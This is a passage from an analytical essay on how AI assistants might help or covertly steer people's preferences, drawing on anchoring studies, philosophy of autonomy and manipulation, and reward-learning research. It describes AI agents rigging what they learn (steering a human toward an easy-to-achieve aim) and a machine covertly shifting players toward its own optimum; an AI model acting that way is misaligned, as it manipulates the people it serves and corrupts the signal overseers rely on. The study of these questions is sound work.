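|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money to hear a longer noise, but those who began with the shortest noise wanted more at every length. The first prices, $3.78 and $5.16, were fairly close even though one noise was six times as long. From there, one group adjusted upwards and the other downwards. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, because people respond consistently to differences but start from an arbitrary level.

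Another experiment gave 44 students the same three anchors in opposite orders. The researchers paired three different noises with 10, 50 and 90 cents for one group, and with 90, 50 and 10 cents for the other. At the end, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63. The first anchor therefore had a stronger effect than the latest one. This is path dependence in Page's sense, at least within a session, since both groups had met the same anchors by then.

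Trading with others didn't remove the effect of the arbitrary anchor. When students in groups of six to eight bid against each other for the right to be paid to listen to sounds, bids within each group became more alike, but groups with a 10-cent anchor and groups with a one-dollar anchor did not converge. The average payment per sound was 8 cents with the low anchor and 59 cents with the high one.

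Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people may not know whether an experience is good or bad, in some cases even after trying a sample of it.

### What stays stable

Later studies have weakened the case for large anchoring effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to the abstract quoted by Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, describes strong and consistent evidence in early experiments and weaker, less consistent effects in later ones. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) contrasts the inconsistent results for preferences with the robust effects of anchors on factual estimates. The threefold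 difference in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to how much an arbitrary number usually changes people's valuations.

The original experiments also contain some of the best evidence for the opposing view that people have stable underlying interests. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, whatever their social security number. When the students who had priced the longer noises ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, neither the anchor nor the order of the lengths had a detectable effect on the ranking. The students seem to have known how much they disliked the noise, but not how to express it in dollars.

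Kanwal and Tran stress change, but they also cite further evidence for stability. People often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, and people in different cultures organise their values around a similar small set, including security, achievement and benevolence. Choosing something can make a person like it more, but mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain.

The same arbitrariness appears when no money is involved. In the last experiment of the 2003 paper, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the noise. The researchers first asked them to compare a medium-sized drink with either one or three minutes of noise. Those asked about one minute were later willing to listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those asked about three minutes for up to 162 seconds. People in both groups would listen for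 longer to avoid a larger drink.

People can know that they want less of two unpleasant things without knowing how much of one they would accept to avoid the other. The same may be true of a walker who wants to save energy and feel steady, or a student who wants to remember more and have more free time. Such a person has a definite optimum of their own when one option is better in every respect they care about. When they have to trade one thing for another, the first trade-off an assistant suggests may influence which trade-offs they come to see as reasonable.

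Experience may gradually settle some of these trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say that most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences mainly when they are new to something. On this view, an assistant has the most influence over beginners, who also have the least experience to judge its help. But a preference can become stable either because someone has learned what suits them or because they have stayed consistent with an arbitrary first answer, and an observer may be unable to tell which.

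People rarely have experience with their largest decisions, such as choosing a career. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that help usually presupposes a task, a goal or a life plan, and that people often face these decisions before they have settled on one. In Ji's example, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, but AI then unsettles the entry-level jobs the student had expected. Ji proposes judging an AI system partly by whether it strengthens people's ability to form, question and revise their goals. This standard doesn't require the person to have an optimum already, but it is harder to measure than progress towards a fixed goal.

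### Governing the course of change

Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences and should not aim to. Their proposal, which they call Constructive Alignment, is to govern how preferences develop over time. They separate four layers of preference (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values) and represent the person's beliefs separately from all four. The system should try to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

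- **Inner coherence.** It should limit conflict between the layers, such as a goal of earning more for one's family that leaves no time for them.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** Preferences should stay close to what they would have been under some reference policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
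- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Treating beliefs separately adds a way to distinguish Bob from Diana. By reflective endorsement alone, both changes would be acceptable, since Bob now believes the conspiracy theories, Diana now has more energy, and each is glad of the change. But the theories presumably make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't involve any falsehood. The same constraint would stop the AI from exaggerating the dangers of dehydration to Charlie. It might also forbid the exaggerated on-screen movements that seemed to help stroke patients, because they gave patients a belief about their arm that was false at first.

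Carroll and colleagues anticipate part of this approach. They agree that it usually makes sense to model changes in belief and preference separately, but doubt that current methods can reliably tell the two apart. When a system learns from what people click or approve of, its data reflect the combined effect of their beliefs, moods and wants.

Kanwal and Tran also argue that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, because inaction always passes the test. Inaction does always meet the first requirement, but ParetoUD rejects it if another policy is better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest, so it recommends intervening with Charlie. Their broader criticism still applies to Bob and Diana, whose versions disagree.

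They acknowledge that their framework leaves many choices open, including how to measure conflict between layers, how much regret is acceptable and how to estimate well-being. The choice of reference policy is especially important. They suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, so the same change in a pupil could be excessive compared with minimal intervention but normal compared with a tutor. They also concede that no intervention is a poor standard for someone whose preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction.

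The formula for bounded influence shows how much such details matter. At each moment, it takes the gap between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the reference policy. It limits both the sum of the gaps and the size of each gap. Suppose a preference runs from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.1 that lasts 100 weeks adds up to 10, while a gap of 0.5 that lasts ten weeks adds up to 5. The limit on the sum therefore restricts a small lasting change, such as a new taste for vegetables, more than a large temporary one.

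Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences change, but as written, it limits how far preferences may be from the reference at any moment. A system could therefore move them the full permitted distance in a single step. A limit on speed would have to compare the distance from the reference at each step with the distance at the previous step.

### Following preferences through repeated use

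To apply any of these proposals, researchers need to know how people's preferences change as they use an AI system. The experiments that Kanwal and Tran cite mostly concern social media. In one with 689,003 Facebook users, changes to the feed altered the emotions people expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. In a third study, access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made it more similar from person to person.

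These studies make it plausible that AI systems can change preferences, but none of the three tracked the same people's preferences through repeated use of an AI assistant. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to different assistants and asking them about the same trade-offs before, during and after several months of use. It could also ask people beforehand what they think of the changes they might undergo, and compare their answers with what they think of those changes afterwards.

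The first round of questions could affect the results. The pricing experiments suggest that people try to stay consistent with their first answers, so participants who say what they want before using the assistant might hold on to those preferences more firmly than they otherwise would. The study would then underestimate the assistant's influence. The researchers could check for this by skipping the first round for some randomly chosen participants.

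## Can the person's own approval tell assistance from steering?

We can ask a person whether an assistant helped or steered them, but the answer can depend on when we ask. A stroke patient might agree to the mitt in advance, hate wearing it and be grateful a year later. Some philosophers and economists rely on consent beforehand, and some on approval afterwards. Others look at how the person came to have the new preference, or at how much control they had while it was changing.

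The difficulty with all of these tests is that the assistance may itself have produced the approval people give at the end. But if a person's earlier self could veto every change it didn't already want, teachers could hardly teach anyone to love something new.

### Consent beforehand

By this test, assistance is legitimate if the person agreed to it knowing the restrictions, their probable effects and the alternatives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets similar conditions for public policy in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020). He argues that regulators should normally respect people's choices about their own lives, but only if those choices are well enough informed and not too distorted by bias.

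Consent explains why the same restriction can serve one person and oppress another. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) calls deliberately limiting one's own options *precommitment*. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, so their wish to stay together leads to the restriction. By contrast, people who can't escape a ruler may come to admire the ruler because they have no choice.

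But a restriction can also replace the wish that led to it. As Elster points out, the couple's feelings might have changed if they had been free to leave. Some people avoid marriage to be sure that the restriction isn't why they are still together.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has identified a deeper limit on consent, which arises in what she calls *transformative experience*. By the definitions quoted in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015), such an experience teaches people something they could not have learned without it and substantially changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. People can agree to become parents, but they can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and the preferences they use to decide may change as a result.

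The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that parenthood may then not be transformative for that person. This preserves the argument but narrows it, since one person may be able to give informed consent to an experience when another can't. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, objects that other goods, such as achievement, matter much more than finding out what an outcome is like. If so, people could base their consent on what they know about those goods.

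Asking people who have already been through the change helps less than it seems. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all people who give birth find it miraculous, but only one in ten of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who hasn't decided about the epidural can't assume their own chance of finding birth miraculous is one half.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested making such decisions less abrupt and easier to reverse, as couples do when they live together before marrying. But small steps have their own danger because their effects accumulate. Love can transform two people over decades, though no single coffee or dinner does. Similarly, someone who delegates a little more of a task to an AI system each week can agree to every step without ever agreeing to lose the skill.

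### Approval afterwards

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler hold that *nudges*, which make one choice more likely without ruling out the others, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which finds the route after the driver has chosen the destination. This test's main attraction is that it stops the assistant from replacing the person's aims with its own.

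The person's own approval works well as a test for people who already know what they want. In Sunstein's example, Luke has heart disease, sometimes forgets his medicine, and is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. The test also works for a smoker who has been trying to quit and finally succeeds because of the pictures on the packet.

Scholars disagree about how many people want help with self-control. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control problem. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that the question counted any problem, however small, in any part of life, and that it began by telling people that many others believe they have one. Sugden would rather count how many people choose to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users let gamblers lock their accounts for a fixed period by pressing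 a button, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900.

Approval is least informative when people would approve of whatever happened. Sunstein describes Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. Thomas has the operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by accepting. He is equally content in both cases.

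Sunstein concedes that the test can't be used to choose between the two kinds of advice, but thinks it still rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria puts the salads in front and a customer ends up disliking them, the nudge has failed. To choose among the remaining nudges, he would study people's welfare directly or see what well-informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves.

Sugden doubts that Thomas would stay content. Shortly before the operation, he might read a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Sugden thinks the doctor has put Thomas in a context that brings out one of his possible judgments, rather than giving him a new preference. Since Thomas's judgment depends on the context, it can't determine which context he should choose in. Sugden also objects to Sunstein's fallback. When Thaler and Sunstein study welfare, they tend to reconstruct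 the consistent preferences that people supposedly have underneath their mistakes, and Sugden sees no psychological basis for assuming that such preferences exist.

The noise experiments partly support Sugden, because the first price that students considered affected all their later ones. But the students' ranking of the noise among other annoyances hardly changed, so some judgments are stable across contexts, and an assistant can reasonably rely on those.

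The problem is worse when the change is large. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy either way. One example is the decision whether to give a deaf child a cochlear implant. Surgeons ideally implant the device before age three, so the parents have to choose for the child. An adult who grew up in a deaf community and one who grew up hearing may each be glad of their parents' decision, but neither can say what the other life would have been like for them.

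Requiring the person's approval both before and after a change would stop an assistant from justifying its influence solely by approval it had produced, but it would rule out too much. Sunstein describes a driver who enjoys talking on the phone while driving, stops after seeing vivid warnings, and can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. The earlier driver wanted to keep talking, so the double test would reject the warnings. Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted combination of the person's past and future values. This gives neither self a veto, but somebody has to set the weights, and an assistant that sets them can favour the self it is about to create.

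### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

*Sour grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If someone then forbids him to eat them, he loses nothing by his own judgment, but his contentment can't justify the ban, because he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls preferences *adaptive* when they change in this way without the person intending it. He distinguishes this from *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics advised.

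Elster suggests telling adaptation from learning by checking whether the new preference reverses when the old conditions return. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If the preference reverses when the labourer goes back to the farm, it was probably habit or resignation. If it lasts, it may come from having learned about both lives.

A lasting preference doesn't prove that someone has learned what suits them. Elster warns that addiction can also last. A habit that comes from motor memory can last too, as in the wrist experiment.

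Elster also checks whether the person is free to do otherwise. If someone wants to do something and knows they are free not to, a lack of alternatives can't explain the desire, though other disreputable causes still could. Elster tentatively proposes, too, that a change in the available options should never reverse a strict preference. A free person might rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. If the same person, once inside, would rather be a guard, the reversal suggests that the camp has shaped the preference.

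One objection is that adaptation makes people happier, and taking it away may leave them only with frustration. Elster thinks that even if the Industrial Revolution made people want more than they could get, and so left them less satisfied than their grandparents, the gain in autonomy could still be worth the lost satisfaction. Similarly, he argues, we wouldn't want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

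This reply is convincing in the case of people who had never been able to consider another life, but it leaves open how much frustration an assistant may cause for the sake of autonomy. Giving people experience of every alternative also has a drawback. Someone brought up in the city and the countryside in alternate years would choose between them with more information, but Elster thinks they would have less character.

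### Would the person have resisted?

Consistency among a person's present wants doesn't show that those wants are their own. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that brainwashers could manipulate an entire life coherently, and looks instead at how the person came to have the wants.

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

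- they did not resist its development when they attended to the process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance
- their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The test doesn't rule out any particular way of forming a desire. Christman argues that for any process that seems to destroy autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form their desires that way. For example, a person might ask a hypnotist to make them dislike cigarettes, and the resulting dislike could still be their own.

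The test also leaves more room for education than giving the earlier self a veto would. A child who hates practising scales may not resist coming to love music. Many children never think about how their tastes are developing, but we can ask whether they would have objected if they had.

That question is hard to answer because the process may have shaped the standards the person uses to judge it. Christman sees this danger in a similar account by Robert Young, on which a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Conditioning could be strong enough that the person would still identify with the desire after learning its origin. The condition about self-reflection is meant to exclude such cases, but schooling also affects how people reflect and what they think is worth resisting. To distinguish schooling from brainwashing, we have to decide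 which influences inhibit reflection and which develop it. We can't rely on the person's own answer to decide this, because their ability to reflect is in doubt.

Christman rejects requiring the person to have objectively good reasons for the desire, because this would separate autonomy from the judgments real people make. Mele notes another gap in the rationality condition, which covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Someone who formed a desire sensibly but has since lost the ability to think rationally about it would still pass. In correspondence with Mele, Christman agreed that the person must also be minimally rational now. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, examines the later form of the account, which requires that the person not feel alienated from the desire.

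### Control over the change

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that a change in people's values is legitimate to the extent that they determine it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. She treats whether the new values are good as a separate question.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel at first, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after a recommendation system keeps showing videos about it. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's does not, though both end up with the same taste. Finley's case falls in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the system may have made it harder to stop and think.

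Ammann also considers it wrong to block a legitimate change. John Stuart Mill gives one argument for this view, which is that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. People can lose that ability even if nobody forbids them to change. Students who judge their education by their grades may stop noticing curiosity and wisdom, and an AI assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a person's existing tastes may keep them from finding new ones. The careful helper who corrects every large departure from a habit does something similar.

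The main objection is that some worthwhile changes can't safely stop halfway. Crossing a hanging bridge may be worthwhile even if stopping in the middle would be dangerous, and a person might endorse a change like that both now and after long reflection. Ammann finds this objection reasonable but hesitates to rely on what an ideally informed self would want, because nobody knows what that is and there might be several such selves. Ammann accepts that the test will reject some good changes, and thinks that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

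Another difficulty is that other people have already shaped everyone's values. Leaders have long encouraged nationalism for their own ends, and employers may have helped to instil the desire for professional success. Ammann agrees that people can never fully escape the ideas around them. The test can therefore compare how much control two people had over their values, but it can't identify anyone whose values are entirely their own work.

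### Aspiration as a way between the two selves

Agnes Callard's account of aspiration offers a way to justify growth without relying on either self alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an aspiring wine connoisseur can't yet taste what makes a wine good but suspects there is something to appreciate. This gives them what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason, a provisional reason based on an incomplete grasp of some good. They act on it, come to see more, and gradually acquire the value they were looking for.

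Paul answered the problem of transformative experience by saying that people could choose a new life to discover what it is like. Callard objects that this gives them no way to rank one discovery above another. An aspirant does have some idea of what they are after, and can use it to choose.

Aspiration solves the problem well in Daniel's case. He didn't love jazz at first, so a veto based on his existing tastes would have stopped him. His approval afterward would be weak evidence, because Elsa approves too. The change is justified because Daniel was trying throughout to learn to appreciate jazz and could compare what he found with what he had hoped for.

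But it doesn't cover people who weren't aspiring to anything, such as a reluctant pupil or the driver who liked talking on the phone. An assistant can also create the aspiration. Elsa may have joined the cult freely because she hoped to find something valuable there.

Even a sincere aspiration often leaves the endpoint open. The tennis pupil's wish for a better backhand justifies months of awkward practice, but it gives no reason to choose one good stroke over another. The less a person knows about what they are looking for, the more an assistant can fill in. Universities are a large-scale example. Jennifer Morton observes that students may enter elite institutions with no wish to protect the elite and leave as members of it, with a stake in protecting it, which probably isn't what they hoped to get from an education.

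### The mitt and the machine

Most of these tests approve of the stroke therapy, but they disagree about the game in which the machine adjusted its rule until players reached its own optimum:

| Test | Stroke therapy | Machine adjusting its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | passes | fails |
| Approval afterwards | usually passes | depends on the comparison |
| Adaptive preferences | passes | passes |
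| Would they have resisted? | passes | probably fails |
| Control over the change | passes | mostly fails |
| Aspiration | passes if the patient wants the arm back | doesn't apply |

Stroke patients can give better-informed consent than most people facing a large change, because they remember having two good arms. They can't know how they will respond, but they could learn a good deal from a one-day trial before committing to two weeks, since much of the rise in arm use tends to come on the first day. The players of the game agreed to keep a bar small, but they couldn't see the machine's aim, so they hadn't agreed to be moved towards it.

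Approval afterwards is less decisive in both cases. A patient may be content after regaining use of the weaker arm, but also after learning to manage with the stronger one. In the game, players at the machine's optimum do better than they would against the fixed machine but worse than where they started, so whether they should approve depends on which comparison they make.

Both cases pass Elster's checks. After treatment, the patient is free to use the stronger arm again, so necessity doesn't explain a continuing wish to use the weaker one. In the game, the player prefers a smaller bar throughout, but the machine changes which bar each cursor position produces. Under the starting rule, a position of 0.2 is better than 0, but under the final rule 0 is better, with a cost of 0.096 against about 0.112. The player's preferences can therefore seem to reverse when their wants haven't changed,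 so a test for distorted wants doesn't detect what the machine did.

Christman's test does better here, if we count the choice of a cursor position as a desire. Players who had understood how the machine was learning would probably have resisted by holding the cursor still, though they might not have bothered, since their pay didn't depend on the result. Christman (1993) reconsiders the narrow focus on desires in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, and the game is a reason to do so. The patient, by contrast, keeps a diary and works on the change every day, and may resent the mitt without resisting the wish to use the arm.

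Ammann's account is about values, but we can extend it to habits. The patient can take the mitt off, but the player, who can move the cursor at any time, has no way of knowing how to redirect the machine.

The extended account also applies to patients who never receive the therapy. A therapist who teaches a patient to rely on the stronger arm, without letting them find out what the weaker one can do, may be blocking a change the patient would have chosen. A patient who says they don't miss using the weaker arm may, like Elster's fox, have stopped wanting to use it only because early attempts failed, or they may have good reasons, such as the hours of training involved. A short trial would help tell the two apart, but the patient would have to agree to it, and someone who sincerely doesn't want to use the arm has little reason to agree.

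## Can the assistant's procedure tell assistance from steering?

Instead of relying on the person's approval, an observer can examine how the assistant goes about its work.

### Learning what someone wants without influencing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an AI agent that must learn what to aim for while acting on what it has learned so far. Such an agent can gain by influencing what it learns. For example, if it learns by asking a human, it does better when the human names an aim that is easy to achieve.

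They define two properties that limit this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't change, on average, what it learns. More exactly, the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probabilities, must be the same for every policy it could follow, from every point in the process.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that it can't change. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen, R a reward function and μ a possible environment. There must then be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

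P(R | h) = the sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions affect how much it discovers about μ, but not which R goes with each μ.

In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child earns 10 with the banker's reward function and only 1 with the doctor's. Which property holds depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

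| The parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and either career is equally likely | none | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other says | none on average, but decisive when they disagree | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | decides the career | riggable |

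In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, but the child still does, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored one point higher on both the banker's measure and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice when it follows its best policy.

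An unriggable process can still go wrong. In a simulated version of the example, the agent must walk to a parent. The father is nearer, but the researchers count the mother's answer as correct. The agent asks the father and expects an average reward of 5.2. The parents disagree half the time, so its true average is 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that walks to the mother. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* gives a simpler example in which an agent can wait for a human to confirm its aim or pick one at random. Both give the same odds, but the agent learns nothing about what the human wants by picking at random.

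### What the definitions require of restrictions

These definitions describe machines that learn aims, but we can extend them to people by replacing the learned aim with the person's endpoint and the agent's policy with the series of restrictions. Assistance is unriggable if the average endpoint is the same whichever series the assistant chooses. The landscape with two minima fails this test, since reversing two restrictions moves the endpoint from 1.04 to −0.96. To be uninfluenceable, assistance must also leave each person at an endpoint that depends only on facts settled before the assistance began, such as the person's build.

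A trial that only counts outcomes can miss whether people reached the ones that suit them. Suppose a one-handed backhand suits half the pupils at a tennis school and a two-handed one suits the rest. The school has to choose between two programmes before it assesses anyone. One leads every pupil to the stroke that suits them, and the other leads every pupil to the stroke that doesn't. Half the pupils end up with each stroke under either programme, so the counts would be the same.

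Both properties are too strict as standards for human assistance. If a stroke patient can settle into either of two lasting states, the therapist can't avoid affecting which one, because stopping early is also a choice. Most patients would also want to be able to correct their therapist, but according to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs.

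The properties are also too weak to tell assistance from steering. A child who concludes "banker" whatever the parents say has an uninfluenceable learning process, because nothing the child does changes the conclusion. Likewise, a teacher whose every method leads every pupil to two hands would satisfy both properties.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that works for any learning process. The designer tells the agent to pursue the aim it would have learned under some default policy. For example, that aim could be the reward someone would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but gains nothing by doing so. The equivalent for an assistant is to serve the preferences a person would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues' "natural shifts" objective does this, and it pushes Derek into a life of poetry that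 he dislikes.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying. Coercion, by contrast, openly constrains people's options, so they know what to object to.

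By this definition, neither a mitt on the stronger hand nor a ban on two-handed strokes is manipulation, however much they constrain people. The exaggerated movements that some stroke patients saw on a screen are a better candidate for manipulation. The machine that adjusted its rule in the bar game also had a hidden aim, but it relied on players responding well, not on a weakness in them.

Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. That suggests disclosure as a remedy, but the assistant may have to disclose a great deal. In the bar game, telling players the machine's current rule wouldn't have been enough.

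The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a teenager nagging for a new phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to do it covertly and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the teenager isn't trying to hide anything.

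Hidden influence can also be worth having. Susser and colleagues think that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, but accept that the benefit might justify the harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation* questions whether there is a harm, arguing that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces autonomy has to show it by testing.

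### Faulty attitudes and arranged situations

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. For example, a false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. His 2025 definition covers any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. The chess students who kept pressing the button may have made that mistake, though nobody seems to have designed the button to cause it.

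According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubt that pressure always works through such lapses. They also ask whether the badness of a mistake can explain why manipulation feels like a violation.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do. If bypassing reason means any non-rational influence, the definition also covers vivid warnings about texting while driving, which don't seem manipulative. Moti Gorin suggests that a manipulator deliberately uses a process that fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses the person's reasoning. Massimo Renzo goes further, arguing that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons against them.

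Renzo's account comes closest to describing the bar game, where the machine depended on sensible replies. But the players were right about which cursor position gave the smallest bar, so it is hard to find a fault in their thinking.

An example from Joel Rudinow helps explain why. A man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal, and a police officer believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man deceived the officer, but he influenced the psychiatrist only by arranging her situation.

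Restrictions often influence people the way the man influenced the psychiatrist. Claudia Mills and some others reserve the word "manipulation" for influence on a person's attitudes, so their theories don't cover an assistant that steers by changing what each action leads to. The Encyclopedia's entry says that philosophers still lack a good account of how these two kinds of influence differ and whether the difference matters morally.

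Most of these theories also assume that someone intends the influence. But a program that tests many versions of an app and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention longest could end up using tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk's theory handles this by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the person. The machine in the bar game fits this description well, because it compared only its own costs.

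### Withdrawing support

Teachers have a more practical way to judge help: they ask whether the learner eventually manages without it. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term *scaffolding* in 1976 to describe how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid they couldn't have built alone. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) lists the six kinds of help they identified. One was reducing the number of things the child had to control, so scaffolding included restrictions from the start.

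Wood, Bruner and Ross also argued that children must be able to recognise a solution before they can produce one. That ability gives the child a standard for judging the tutor's help, although the tutor chose the goal of building a pyramid.

Other researchers later named the gradual withdrawal of help "fading". *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) considers fading essential to scaffolding and calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence". Pea doesn't mean this as a criticism, since many activities are impossible without computers. Permanent support, such as a prosthesis, isn't in itself a sign of steering.

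In *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, Wood and Wood (1999) turned fading into a rule for software that teaches algebra. The program has five levels of help, from general feedback to a demonstration of the next step. After a level 3 hint, the next hint is at level 2 if the pupil succeeds and at level 4 if the pupil asks for more help instead. Pupils decide when to ask, so their actions largely determine how much help they get. A tutor who follows such a rule has less freedom to choose a series of restrictions that suits the tutor.

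The evidence that this rule improves learning is weak. Stone describes a 1978 experiment in which 32 three-year-olds learned to build the pyramid in one of four ways. The eight whose tutor followed the rule did best when they later worked alone, but nobody had tested the children's skill beforehand. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, reports that Nienke Smit and colleagues repeated the experiment with 285 children and found no benefit. Children did just as well when the tutor simply demonstrated, gave only verbal instructions, or alternated between the least and the most help.

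These experiments compared ways of adjusting help during a lesson. They didn't compare withdrawing help with keeping it, so the case for withdrawal rests on the value of independence rather than on faster learning.

Withdrawal doesn't rule out steering either, because an assistant can wait until the person has settled where it wants them and then step back, as the tennis teacher may have done. Pea has a similar worry about software that makes students use scientists' categories. The students may only be "parroting" the categories, and teachers can't tell without seeing what students do once the software is gone.

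### Four practical tests

An observer who can't read the assistant's intentions can still ask four questions about its procedure.

*Would a different order of restrictions lead to a different result?* This test adapts Armstrong and colleagues' idea of unriggability and Page's definition of path dependence. If the answer is yes, the assistant's choice of order needs a justification beyond the fact that the restrictions had to come in some order. The Encyclopedia's entry makes this point with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

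Nobody can put the same person through both orders from the same starting point. Researchers often deal with this by giving people one treatment and then the other, but that works only if the effects of the first wear off, and this test is supposed to show whether they do. They can compare groups instead, but a group average can hide a programme that gives every pupil the wrong stroke. Steering can also pass the test, as in the bar game, where the machine led players to its own optimum from two different starting rules.

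One test is whether the person stays at the new optimum after the assistance ends. Ecologists use this test on lakes, and Elster uses a version of it on preferences. But staying may only show hysteresis, and leaving doesn't prove that the assistant was steering. The walkers, for example, had good reason to drop their new gait once the exoskeleton was off.

In the landscape with two minima, a small push after release doesn't show whether the assistant helped a person or steered them. A person moved from −0.96 to 0 goes on to 1.04, and a person moved from 1.04 to −0.2 goes on to −0.96, so both seem to have changed their minds. To learn anything about their preference, we would have to let them settle at each minimum and then choose between the two from memory.

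One test, inferred from the walking experiments, is whether the person has experienced the alternatives. The failure of the sweeping metronome suggests that the experience has to last long enough to be informative. If an alternative takes practice, as using a weak arm does, a first attempt will also make it look worse than it is.

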